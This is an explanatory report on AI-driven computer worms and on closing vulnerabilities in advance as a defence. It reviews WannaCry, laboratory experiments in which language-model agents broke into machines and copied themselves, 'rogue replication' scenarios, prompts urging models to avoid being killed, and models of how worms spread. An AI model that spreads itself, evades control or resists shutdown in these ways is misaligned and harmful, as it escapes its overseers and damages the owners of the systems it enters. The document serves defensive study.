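# Finding and closing vulnerabilities in advance as a defence against self-spreading AI-driven software

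## Worms, the openings they use, and the idea of closing them first

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another without a person directing each step. Unlike a virus, it does not have to attach itself to an existing file or program to spread. IEEE's *Worm*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association, lists the ways worms get in: network services, parts of the operating system, application software and the mechanisms that check users' identities. Traditionally, programmers had to choose a worm's way in beforehand and write it into the code. In 2026 researchers demonstrated an AI-driven worm in the laboratory. It uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to work out a separate attack for each machine it reaches.

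One defence is to search software and networks for exploitable weaknesses and remove them before a worm arrives. Security teams did this long before anyone built an AI-driven worm, but they now face a new kind of attacker and can use language models to help with the search.

### Terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the owner did not permit, such as a bug in a file-sharing service that lets a stranger run programs on the machine. An intruder can also log in to a security camera that still has its factory password, even though the camera works as its maker intended. "Opening" is a broader term that covers vulnerabilities, misconfigurations (such as a customer database that anyone on the internet can read), default passwords and stolen credentials. The distinction matters in practice because a software maker can repair a vulnerability for all its customers with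 one update, while a bad password has to be changed on each device.

An exploit is working code, or a working series of steps, that uses a vulnerability. A famous example is EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency developed against Windows. A known flaw is a vulnerability that has already been published, usually with a fix available. The one EternalBlue uses is listed as CVE-2017-0144 in the public catalogue of known flaws. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed, and it can later become a known flaw. The Windows flaw was a zero-day for the several years that the agency knew about it without telling Microsoft. A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability, such as the Windows update that Microsoft released for this flaw in March 2017. A patch protects a machine only after it is installed.

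*Attack surface*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Switching on file sharing and remote login enlarges a laptop's attack surface. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its openings. A hospital, for example, might pay a team to try to break into its booking system and report how far they got.

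### WannaCry

The best-known worm of the older kind, WannaCry, appeared on 12 May 2017. It locked the files on Windows computers and demanded about $300 in bitcoin to release them. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending in Britain, reported in its *Investigation* (2017) that the worm affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other National Health Service (NHS) services. It locked staff out of devices at 34 of them, and the other 46 reported disruption, often because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five trusts had to divert ambulances, and NHS England estimated that the NHS cancelled more than 19,000 appointments.

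WannaCry spread through a single vulnerability in the part of Windows that computers use to share files. Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017) explained that the worst flaws in that component could let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. Microsoft had released the patch on 14 March, 59 days before the outbreak. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install it. It later told the National Audit Office that all the infected organisations shared this vulnerability, and that most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. Machines on the obsolete Windows XP, for which no public patch yet existed, were a minority. Old equipment therefore explains less of the damage than one might expect, since a free patch was already available for most of the infected machines.

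A kill switch stopped the WannaCry outbreak, not patching. Before doing its damage, the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it shut itself down if it got an answer. On the evening of 12 May a security researcher activated the switch by registering the address, and the worm stopped locking devices. This was more luck than defence. The Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* described two altered versions of the worm. One contacted a different address, which somebody then registered too. The other had no kill switch, but its payload was corrupted, and the alert reported no sighting of it outside the laboratory. A competent author could presumably have written a working version without the switch.

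The kill switch also did not repair any of the affected computers. Between 15 May and mid-September, the health service identified another 92 organisations whose systems were contacting WannaCry's address, though some may have done so as part of their own security work. Later in 2017 another worm, NotPetya, used the same Windows vulnerability and caused over $10 billion of damage worldwide.

The patch made each machine that had it immune, since WannaCry had no second method to fall back on. Technicians hurried to install it over the weekend of the outbreak, and by Sunday evening 44% of family doctors' practices in England had done so. The National Audit Office found that properly managed internet-facing firewalls would also have guarded organisations against infection, whether or not they had patched. Its head, Amyas Morse, called WannaCry "a relatively unsophisticated attack" that basic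 security practice could have prevented. His judgement is fair, but it depends on the worm having only one exploit.

### When a language model chooses the attack

Some older worms carried several exploits, but their authors had always fixed the list in advance. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) argues that patching has worked because this list was finite, so a worm could no longer spread once defenders had removed the flaws it relied on. Even a program with hundreds of ready-made exploits still runs the checks its author wrote, in the order its author set, and cannot analyse a machine that its author did not foresee.

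By contrast, the worm that Guan and colleagues built and released inside a sealed test network examines a machine for likely weaknesses, tries an attack, and revises its plan if the attack fails. It can exploit published software flaws, as well as mistakes for which no ready-made exploit exists, such as a careless permission setting or a password left in a file on another machine. Patching a single vulnerability therefore closes only one path into a machine, and the worm can still search for others.

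Suppose a machine has five openings, and a worm that can try them all has a 30% chance of success with each, independently of the others. Its chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Closing one opening lowers that only to 76%, while closing four lowers it to 30%. Against a worm like WannaCry, which relied on one opening, closing that opening would have removed the risk from that worm, and closing the other four would have achieved nothing. The numbers are invented and the independence is a simplification, since one update often removes several flaws and one stolen password may open many machines. Even so, the example shows that one well-chosen repair is no longer enough to make a machine safe, though nearly every repair now lowers the risk.

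A worm that tailors its own attacks also changes the economics of attacking. Guan and colleagues describe a trade-off that attackers used to face. Skilled people could tailor an attack to one target at considerable expense, or a worm could hit very many targets at almost no cost per machine, provided they all shared the same flaw. An unusual mistake on one unimportant server was therefore fairly unlikely to be exploited, because it was not worth an expert's time and no worm's author would write code for it. A worm that can write that code itself removes much of this protection.

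An adaptable worm still needs an opening that its language model is able to exploit, but that opening does not have to be a zero-day. Guan and colleagues point out that most real attacks rely less on new discoveries than on disclosed vulnerabilities, unpatched systems and misconfigurations, and their own worm exploits the same kinds of weakness. This is mildly encouraging for defenders, because owners could find and remove a large share of the weaknesses that an AI-driven worm can use today.

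### Criminal worms and rogue agents

Discussions of self-spreading AI often mix two different fears. In the first, a criminal or a government deliberately releases an AI-driven worm for money, sabotage or spying. Guan and colleagues study this case, with a human attacker who starts the worm on one machine and takes no further part. In the second, an AI agent (a language model with tools that let it act on computers over many steps) copies itself between computers with nobody controlling it, either because it escaped from its developers or because somebody released it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described an early version of this scenario in November 2024 and called it "rogue replication".

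Several research groups have tested whether AI agents can obtain computing power, copy their own code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) onto it, start a new instance and keep their access. Guan and colleagues argue that this work establishes self-replication as an emerging capability, but does not test whether an agent can spread by breaking into one unfamiliar machine after another. They tried to test this in their own experiment. Other researchers have studied malicious text that spreads from one AI email assistant to the next. In those attacks the language model is mainly the target, and the remedies are changes to the design of the assistants.

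It makes little difference to a computer's owner whether an intruder is a criminal's worm or a runaway AI agent, because both can get in through a default password. A criminal's worm can also become a runaway agent. If it runs its language model on stolen hardware, it needs neither an operator nor an account with an AI company, and its author may be unable to recall it. Closing openings in advance defends only against software that spreads by breaking into computers. It would not stop a rogue agent that had the money to rent them.

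### Find, confirm, fix, install

The defence has two parts, discovery and reduction. Discovery means finding openings by examining software for flaws and red-teaming live networks. Reduction means having fewer openings, including ones nobody has found, by switching off unused services, removing surplus software, and segmenting the network so that each machine can reach only the machines it needs.

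WannaCry illustrates how reduction can protect against a flaw that the defender has not discovered. The US government alert *Indicators Associated With WannaCry Ransomware* (CISA, 2017) advised organisations that could not apply the patch to consider turning off the old version of Windows file sharing and blocking file-sharing traffic at the edge of the network. An administrator who had done both a year earlier, merely to tidy up, would have shut out this line of attack without knowing about the flaw. CISA warned that these steps might cut people off from shared files and devices, and told readers to weigh the benefit against the disruption.

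Finding a flaw is the first of four steps, and it protects nobody until the other three are done. Someone must check that the report is real, new and serious, which is called triage. The software's maker must write a patch, ideally after a private warning that gives it time to do so before the flaw becomes public (coordinated disclosure). The owner of each machine must then install the patch. Different people usually carry out these steps, with different budgets and different reasons to hurry or wait.

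The losses at each stage compound. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a search finds 60% of the flaws in a product, triage correctly confirms 90% of those, the maker fixes 80% of the confirmed flaws, and owners install the patches on 70% of machines. The effort then removes about 30% of the flaws from the average machine. A better search would raise the first number, but if the maker can write only so many patches in a month, the extra discoveries will have to wait. Guan and colleagues recommend AI-assisted searching as a defence against worms like theirs, but they likewise say that discovery is not enough unless defenders can act on it quickly, and they would like the checking of both flaws and patches to be automated.

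Openings that are not software flaws can be closed faster. When a red team finds a default password, the owner can change it that afternoon without waiting for the maker to distribute a patch. But this protects only one device, and somebody has to repeat the search everywhere else.

The people who first found the flaw that WannaCry exploited kept it for their own use, which delayed the fix for years. Installation then failed, even though the patch was out and two alerts had been sent. England's Department of Health had no formal way of knowing which trusts had acted on the alerts. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack and passed none of them, but it had no power to make them improve. Some scanners had Windows XP built in, and trusts could not update these themselves because the suppliers managed the software. Microsoft released a public patch for XP on 13 May,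 the day after the outbreak. Until then, a hospital could protect such a scanner only by taking it off the network.

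## What AI-driven worms needed in order to spread in experiments

Closing vulnerabilities can stop only worms that depend on them, so it matters what the AI-driven worms built so far used to get in. In 2026 two research groups ran software that broke into machines, copied itself and continued from the new machine. Other researchers, including a group at Fudan University in Shanghai, had already tested the copying step alone. All of these experiments used machines set up for the purpose, and how far the results apply to real networks depends largely on the details of those set-ups.

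### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues, mainly at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines (simulated computers). The machines acted as servers, workstations and small connected devices, and ran a mix of Linux and Windows. The team started one copy of the worm on a machine inside the network, gave it no information about the other machines, and left it alone for seven days. They repeated this 15 times.

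The team planted at least one vulnerability in every machine. Some were known flaws, including the Windows file-sharing flaw that WannaCry had used nine years earlier. Others were general weaknesses such as default passwords and careless configuration. They chose the vulnerabilities from standard references, including the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. None was a zero-day, so an owner could in principle have fixed them all beforehand.

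On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities in a run, gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. Guan and colleagues report that it exploited 73.8% of the network and copied itself to 61.8%. The second figure is a share of all 33 machines, but the first is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified. As a share of the whole network, 23.1 machines is 70%. Goldman (2026) repeated this small error in *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares*, reporting that the worm exploited nearly three-quarters of the simulated network.

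Despite these totals, individual attacks often failed. The worm correctly identified the planted weakness in 82% of attempts, but only 44% of its attempts to exploit a weakness succeeded. Once it controlled a machine, it started a copy of itself there 88% of the time. In 66% of the failed exploits, the worm had picked a suitable approach but made a mistake in carrying it out, often by writing faulty code.

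The totals were higher because after one copy of the worm stopped attacking a machine, another could return later and try something else. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 82% of the time. The real attempts were not independent, because some machines were harder to compromise than others, but a vulnerability that is hard to exploit still delays a compromise more than it prevents one.

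The worm was about as good at exploiting general weaknesses as known flaws. Guan and colleagues also averaged the results machine by machine, so that machines with many failed attempts did not count extra. On that measure, the worm succeeded 52% of the time with known flaws and 55% with general weaknesses. A company that had installed every patch and done nothing else would still have had the general weaknesses.

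The worm's success rate varied more between types of attack. It did best at turning ordinary access to a machine into administrator rights, which worked 72% of the time, although it succeeded much less often on Windows. Attacks that exploited Windows permissions, web applications or passwords each worked between 34% and 49% of the time. Password attacks depended partly on luck, because the worm often had to find the right password on another machine first.

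The team also set up three additional machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the worm's language model had finished training. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%), succeeding in 15 of 17 on one machine, 13 of 23 on another and 13 of 27 on the third. It could look up published information while it ran and did not discover the flaws itself. For the two flaws where it did best overall, a single document of public instructions was enough. Owners therefore cannot assume they are safe because a flaw became public after the model was trained. Guan and colleagues add that the worm could take in new disclosures within hours, but they measured success per attempt, not how soon after publication an attack would follow.

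The worm took about five days to reach half the network because it had to query its language model hundreds of times for each target. Older worms spread much faster. Guan and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as models and chips improve.

The language model was also only part of the worm. Guan and colleagues used an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, and it was small enough to run on one GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that runs most large language models). They surrounded it with a program that stored what it had learned, supplied reference material and offered ready-made tools. With this program, they got much more out of the model than earlier evaluators, who had dismissed models of this size as too weak for such attacks. The tools contributed a good deal to the 88% success rate for copying. The team wrote them because the model kept making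 errors when it tried to install the worm unaided. Repeating the result would therefore take considerable engineering skill as well as a free model.

The network was easy to attack. Every machine could reach every other, a layout known as flat, and no antivirus or other detection software was running. The worm also started inside the network, so the experiment did not test whether it could get past the company's outer defences. Guan and colleagues acknowledge all this and call the flat layout a worst case, but they present their results as a challenge to earlier, more reassuring evaluations. These include a 2025 assessment in which none of 17 models completed a full attack against state-of-the-art defences. Guan and colleagues' results do not contradict that finding, because their worm faced no defences.

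The more serious gap for judging advance repair is that every machine had at least one vulnerability. The runs show that the worm could exploit most of the vulnerabilities it encountered, but not how much less it would have spread if somebody had fixed half of them first.

### Palisade's self-copying agents

A month earlier, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, had published a narrower test. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put an AI agent on one machine and gave it the name of a second, which ran a website with a single planted flaw. They told the agent to break in and set up a working language model there. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered queries. The project's websites covered four common classes of web flaw, including broken access control and mishandled database queries.

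The table shows the results for the first of these websites. The Claude models come from Anthropic, the GPT models from OpenAI and the open-weight Qwen models from Alibaba.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
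| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues emphasise the column that leaves out refusals. This is reasonable for measuring ability, because refusals varied with the wording of the task and someone who holds an open-weight model can retrain it not to refuse. But the samples are small. Twelve successes in 36 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 20% to 50%, so the apparent tie between GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B is weak evidence that they are equally capable.

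The rise from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later, came from improvement at moving a very large set of files and getting software to run on an unfamiliar machine, not from better hacking. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6 took full control in 35 of 36 runs and produced working copies in 29 of them. Because the openings were so easy that Anthropic's models already got through them nearly every time, the trend is weak evidence of how quickly models are learning to break into well-maintained systems. The open-weight models had more trouble breaking in, taking full control in between 36% and 81% of the runs they did not refuse.

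Opus 4.6 did not copy itself either. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of these models on their own servers, where an agent using a model over the internet cannot access them. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that the researchers simulated replication by having the hosted models install a copy of Qwen. The copy was a weaker attacker than the model that installed it. The copy installed by Opus 4.6 succeeded in 19% of its own runs against the same website, so a worm started this way would lose much of its skill after the first machine. The original agent would also depend on a service that Anthropic could cut off.

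Only the open-weight models left behind copies as capable as themselves. To test whether those copies could keep spreading, Air and colleagues started new runs from machines that an agent had already taken over and set up. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy on a second target in 9% of runs and on a third target in 6%. In a separate demonstration, they gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different flaw each time and with no further human help. This was one completed chain, so it shows that such spread is possible but not how often it would happen.

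Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets were weak. Each website had one easily exploited flaw and none of the protections that real sites often have, such as a firewall or intrusion detection. Each also stored login details for the machine it ran on, which real websites rarely do, so an intruder would usually need further steps to get from the website to the machine. The agent also did not have to search for a victim, because its instructions named one.

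Palisade has also built a public simulator, which The Decoder describes as extrapolating what would happen if agents could hack and spread as well in the real world as they did in the experiments. Its results depend almost entirely on that assumption. The experiments did not measure how many real machines have vulnerabilities this easy to exploit, and the simulator cannot provide that figure.

### Copying without breaking in

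In a 2025 study, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan gave AI agents direct access to a target machine and tested whether they could set up copies of themselves there. Of the 32 models tested, 11 succeeded, including some with as few as 14 billion parameters (individual weights). Air and colleagues report that one Qwen model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70% of the time. According to the blog post *‘No One Has Done This in the Wild’* (2026), Pan's group had published its first such tests in December 2024, using one model from Meta and one from Alibaba.

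These copies did not have to break in, because the researchers had given them access. The work is evidence that fairly small models can install themselves on a machine, but it did not test whether closing vulnerabilities would keep them out. Several of the same researchers have since studied whether AI systems can break in by themselves. *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) treats this ability as a core part of carrying out harmful cyberattacks without human help, which many international statements on AI safety name as a red line.

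RepliBench, a set of tests published by Sid Black and colleagues in 2025, splits replication into smaller tasks. Air and colleagues note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families. They also cite the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, whose measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But completing the tasks in sequence is harder than passing them separately, because any failure ends the attempt.

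*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the research, compared Pan's study with Black's and judged the evidence on autonomous replication to be speculative and conflicting. It rated Pan's study as weak evidence that current models can replicate autonomously and Black's as weak evidence that they cannot. It noted that neither study showed an AI system replicating over a sustained period through a realistic series of obstacles. That verdict is fair, but both studies date from 2025. The Toronto and Palisade experiments have since combined breaking in and copying in one process, at least against weak targets. Both experiments still left out some of the obstacles the review referred to, such as evading detection.

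Pan's group gave its models prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", and Jessica Ji, who studies AI and security at Georgetown University, has remarked that researchers often set up these scenarios in ways that encourage self-replication. Her objection weakens the case that the results show AI agents want to spread. It matters much less for a criminal's worm, since the criminal would instruct it to spread. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were less concerned about AI running wild than about criminals using agents to automate familiar hacking techniques.

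### The computing power a copy needs

A language model is a much larger file than an ordinary worm. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B is about 119 gigabytes, roughly one byte for each of its 122 billion parameters. Air and colleagues ran it on two H100s, data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Copying 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second, if nothing else slows it down. A transfer of that size may also attract attention, although Air and colleagues point out that companies working with AI routinely move files like this.

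In Palisade's design, every new victim machine must have enough GPU memory to run the model and enough disk space to store it. Few servers on the internet have both. Air and colleagues think that finding machines that have suitable GPUs and that an agent can reach and exploit is probably the main bottleneck for this kind of spread outside the laboratory. This is perhaps the best reason to doubt that their result could soon lead to an epidemic.

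The Toronto worm avoids part of the difficulty by running the language model only on captured machines with a GPU. Copies on other machines send their queries to one of these, so a security camera can spread the worm even though it could never run the model itself. Only 5 of the 33 machines in the test network counted as GPU machines. Once its weights were compressed, the model fitted on a single A100, an older data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Guan and colleagues say the two classes of GPU they used have shipped in the millions over the past four years.

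In the main runs by Guan and colleagues, the worm's model ran entirely on a shared pool of laboratory GPUs, even after the worm had captured a GPU machine, because the team had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several copies of the network at once. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on captured hardware in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The team argues that the shared pool did not make the worm spread further, though they accept that it may have made it spread faster. The worm also had outside computing power from the start, which in the scenario represented machines it had captured earlier. An attacker without such computing power would have to rent or steal a GPU before the worm could start.

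The hardware requirement is falling. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, compared with $5 to $8 for the pair of H100s. It also produced working copies more often than the larger model. Newer models can also do more at the same size. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B produced no working copies in 25 runs, while its successor, with the same number of parameters, produced four in 31.

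Air and colleagues describe Qwen3.6-27B as able to run on consumer hardware. They rely on a threshold from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, under which the best consumer graphics cards can run models of up to 40 billion parameters. That may well be right, but in their own experiments they ran the model on data-centre GPUs. How reliably a worm could run on gaming PCs is still untested, and this matters a great deal because there are far more gaming PCs than machines with data-centre GPUs.

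### What an owner can remove

Spread depended on the same four conditions in both the Toronto and the Palisade experiments. An owner can control some of these conditions much more than others.

- **A reachable machine.** In Toronto every machine could reach every other, and Palisade's agents received the name of a target they could already contact. An owner can remove many of these connections by segmenting the network. Guan and colleagues expect that even basic segmentation would have limited their worm substantially, although they did not test this. Some machines, such as public web servers, have to stay reachable.

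- **An opening.** The Toronto worm used known flaws, misconfigurations and weak or stolen passwords, and Palisade's agents used one web flaw together with login details that the site should not have held. An owner could have removed all of these, given that somebody had found them and, for software flaws, that a fix existed. Fudan's replication tests skipped this condition by granting access, so closing openings would have made no difference to them.

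- **Rights to run code.** Guan and colleagues counted a machine as exploited only when the worm had administrator rights, but they note that it does not strictly need them to copy itself. Giving accounts and programs fewer rights therefore makes the worm's work harder without necessarily stopping it.

- **Computing power.** This is the condition an owner can do least about. A company can guard its own GPU servers with particular care, but the worm may be running its model on someone else's, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A captured machine without a GPU does have to stay in contact with one that has it, however, so an owner who restricts outgoing connections could leave that copy of the worm unable to plan its next attack.

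## How fewer vulnerable machines slow or stop spread

The Toronto experiment did not measure how much closing vulnerabilities would have slowed the worm, but a simple epidemiological model gives an estimate. In this model, closing vulnerabilities slows a worm and reduces the number of machines it infects. If owners also clean infected machines, the worm dies out once the share of exploitable machines falls below a certain level.

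### The model

Suppose a worm can reach N machines, and a share v of them has at least one opening the worm can exploit. Each infected machine attacks a other machines per day, picked at random, and an attack on an exploitable machine succeeds with probability q. Owners clean infected machines at a rate of g per day, so a machine stays infected for 1/g days on average. Cleaning removes the worm but leaves the opening, so the machine can be infected again.

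Let I be the number of machines infected at a given moment. Together they make aI attacks a day. The chance that a random attack lands on a machine that is exploitable and not yet infected is (vN − I)/N. Multiplying these by q gives the new infections per day, and subtracting the machines that owners clean gives the overall rate of change:

dI/dt = aqI(vN − I)/N − gI

At the start of an outbreak, I is much smaller than vN, so the equation reduces to dI/dt = (aqv − g)I. Infections then grow exponentially at the rate aqv − g, doubling every ln 2/(aqv − g) days, where ln 2 is about 0.69. If aqv is smaller than g, the number of infections shrinks.

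The reproduction number R is the average number of machines that one infected machine infects before its owner cleans it. Early in an outbreak, an infected machine infects aqv machines a day for 1/g days, so R = aqv/g. A worm spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Halving v or cleaning machines twice as fast halves R.

Infections from a worm with R above 1 eventually level off, because more and more of its attacks land on machines it already controls. Setting dI/dt to zero gives the number of infected machines at that point, N(v − g/aq). This expression also shows that the worm cannot persist once v is below g/aq.

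*AgentWorm* (2026) applies this kind of model to malicious text that spreads between AI agents. Its values for R depend heavily on the period counted. It gives a range of 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per infected agent in a single round of interaction, and 21 to 32 over the whole time an agent stays infected if operators clean 5% of infected agents per round. Only the second range takes cleaning into account, as the definition above does.

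### A worked example

In this example, q = 0.387, the product of the Toronto worm's 44% success rate at exploitation and its 88% success rate at copying itself. Each infected machine attacks one other per day (a = 1), and owners take ten days on average to clean a machine (g = 0.1). The values of a and g are invented for illustration. The last column is for an outbreak that starts with one infected machine in a network of 10,000.

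| Share exploitable (v) | R | Doubling time | Share of all machines infected in the long run | Days until 1,000 machines are infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.9 | 2.4 days | 74% | 25 |
| 75% | 2.9 | 3.6 days | 49% | 37 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 7.4 days | 24% | 80 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 43 days | 4% | never |
| 20% | 0.8 | none: infections shrink | 0% | never |

The threshold is v = 0.1/0.387, or about 26%. Repairing half the machines halves R, but it triples the doubling time and cuts the long-run number of infections by two thirds. These last two effects are more than proportional because owners keep cleaning machines at the same rate while the worm infects fewer new ones.

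Chance also matters when only one machine is infected, since its owner may clean it before it infects another. In a version of the model that treats infections and cleanings as random events, an outbreak that starts from one machine dies out with probability 1/R, which is 26% when every machine is exploitable and 52% when half are. Repair therefore makes more outbreaks die out early, even when v stays well above the threshold.

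If nobody cleans infected machines, g is zero and the threshold disappears. Each infected machine keeps attacking, so the worm eventually infects every exploitable machine. In the same network of 10,000 machines, it would control half of the exploitable ones after 24 days if all were exploitable, 44 days if half were, and 178 days if a tenth were. Fixing vulnerabilities would still protect the repaired machines and give the other owners more time, but it could not end the outbreak unless owners fixed every vulnerability.

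### A worm that can use several kinds of opening

An adaptive worm makes v harder to reduce. Suppose a worm can use five kinds of opening, each present on 20% of machines and independent of the others. A machine escapes only if it has none of the five, so v = 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The other rates are as before.

| Repairs | Share exploitable (v) | R | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 2.6 | 4.3 days |
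| One kind removed everywhere | 59% | 2.3 | 5.4 days |
| All five kinds halved | 41% | 1.6 | 12 days |
| Four kinds removed everywhere | 20% | 0.8 | none: infections shrink |

To get v below the threshold by reducing all five equally, owners would have to bring each kind down to under 6% of machines.

A worm with a single exploit is much easier to stop. At these rates it would die out without any repair, because only 20% of machines would be vulnerable to it. Real single-exploit worms spread because they attacked far more machines per day. With ten attacks a day, such a worm would have an R of 7.7, but removing the one kind of vulnerability it exploits would still reduce R to zero. An adaptive worm attacking at the same rate would keep spreading until each of the five kinds of vulnerability was present on only about 0.5% of machines.

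A repair fully protects a machine only if it closes the machine's last remaining vulnerability. In this example, the first repairs have a 41% chance of doing so (0.8⁴). Once owners have halved the number of machines with each kind of vulnerability, the chance rises to 66% (0.9⁴), so later repairs help more than earlier ones.

It also matters which machines owners repair. Halving all five kinds of opening takes 5,000 repairs in a network of 10,000 machines and leaves v at 41%. If owners instead spent those repairs on the machines with the fewest openings, they could close every opening on about 4,500 machines and bring v down to 22%, which is below the threshold. This would require a full inventory of every machine's openings, and it would leave the machines with the most openings unrepaired. Still, it suggests that closing every opening on one machine is usually better than closing one opening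 on each of several machines.

### Retries and secure machines

In the model, a worm can retry a machine after a failure, as the Toronto worm did, so making a vulnerability harder to exploit helps less than closing it. Halving q while every machine remains exploitable lowers R to 1.9, the same as repairing half the machines. But 48% of machines end up infected, compared with 24% after the repairs, because the worm can still get into all of them eventually. The model also treats all exploitable machines as equally difficult, whereas in practice a worm infects the easy ones first and slows down once mostly hard ones are left.

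A more serious problem is that the worm in the model spends as much time on a secure machine as on an exploitable one. If it could recognise secure machines immediately and skip them, repairing half the network would hardly slow its early growth. If it spent a fifth as much time on a secure machine as on an exploitable one, the threshold in the worked example would fall from 26% to 6.5%, and with five independent kinds of opening, each would have to be present on fewer than 1.4% of machines.

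The Toronto network contained no secure machines, so nobody knows how much time the worm would have wasted on them, though some evidence suggests it would have been a lot. Guan and colleagues report that when the worm failed to identify a machine's weakness, it had most often inferred a vulnerability that did not exist or kept focusing on a harmless service. A better language model would presumably make these mistakes less often, so the 26% threshold is probably optimistic.

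### Openings that occur together

The five kinds of opening are unlikely to be independent. An owner who neglects updates may well also leave default passwords in place. If the same 20% of machines had all five, v would be only 20% and the worm in the example would die out. If no machine had more than one, v would be 100%.

Overlap between vulnerabilities also changes which repairs help. If the same 20% of machines have all five kinds of vulnerability, removing four kinds everywhere would protect none of those machines. Fixing a random half of each kind would lower the vulnerable share, v, only from 20% to 19%, since almost every one of those machines would still have at least one vulnerability. The same number of repairs would lower v to 10% if owners fixed all five kinds on half of those machines.

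Closing only one route of infection leaves a machine exposed to a worm that can use others. An early example is Nimda, which appeared in September 2001. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) reports that it probably used at least five routes, including email, a flaw in web servers, and back doors left by earlier worms. One infection can therefore create an opening for the next. Nimda spread extensively behind firewalls and was still active months later.

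### Flaws that appear during an outbreak

The share of exploitable machines also rises when somebody publishes a new flaw. Guan and colleagues included three flaws from 2026 in their experiment, and they note that attackers exploited one of them within ten hours of its disclosure. A public exploit for another came out before most versions of Linux had a patch.

Suppose owners have reduced v to 20%, so infections are slowly shrinking. A new flaw then appears on 30% of machines, independently of the old openings, and every owner installs the patch exactly 14 days later. During those two weeks, v is 44%, R is 1.7, and infections grow by a factor of 2.7. After the patch, infections take another 44 days to fall back to their earlier level. If flaws like this appeared more often than about every 58 days, the worm would never disappear.

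If owners had reduced v to 10% beforehand, infections would grow by a factor of only 1.8 and would fall back in 10 days. Reducing v well below the threshold is therefore worth the extra effort, even though the worm dies out either way in the model.

### Well-connected machines

So far every machine could reach every other, as in Toronto. In many real networks, a few machines have very many connections. *Immunization of complex networks*, by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, examines how this affects immunisation, using the same cycle of infection, cleaning and reinfection. Immunising a machine here corresponds to closing every opening on it that a worm could use.

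In simulations of a network where machines had similar numbers of connections, six on average, immunising about 38.5% of them at random eliminated the infection, close to the 36% a simple model had predicted. In a network dominated by a few highly connected hubs, random immunisation weakened the infection only slowly, and eliminating it from a large enough network would have required immunising nearly every machine. Immunising about 16% of machines was enough when the best-connected ones were immunised first.

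A worm that follows connections is much more likely to reach any given hub than any given ordinary machine, and from a hub it can spread to many others. Suppose that 990 machines have 4 connections each and 10 hubs have 400 each. The average machine has about 8 connections, but the machine at the end of a randomly chosen connection has 203 on average. In Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's theory, a worm's ability to spread is proportional to this second average. Repairing half of all machines at random cuts that average from 203 to about 102, while repairing just the 10 hubs cuts it to 4 or less.

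Defenders may not know which machines are the hubs. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of this research, notes that targeted immunisation needs knowledge of the network, which is often only partial. One alternative is to pick machines at random and immunise one neighbour of each. Hubs are neighbours of many machines, so this method tends to find them without a map of the network.

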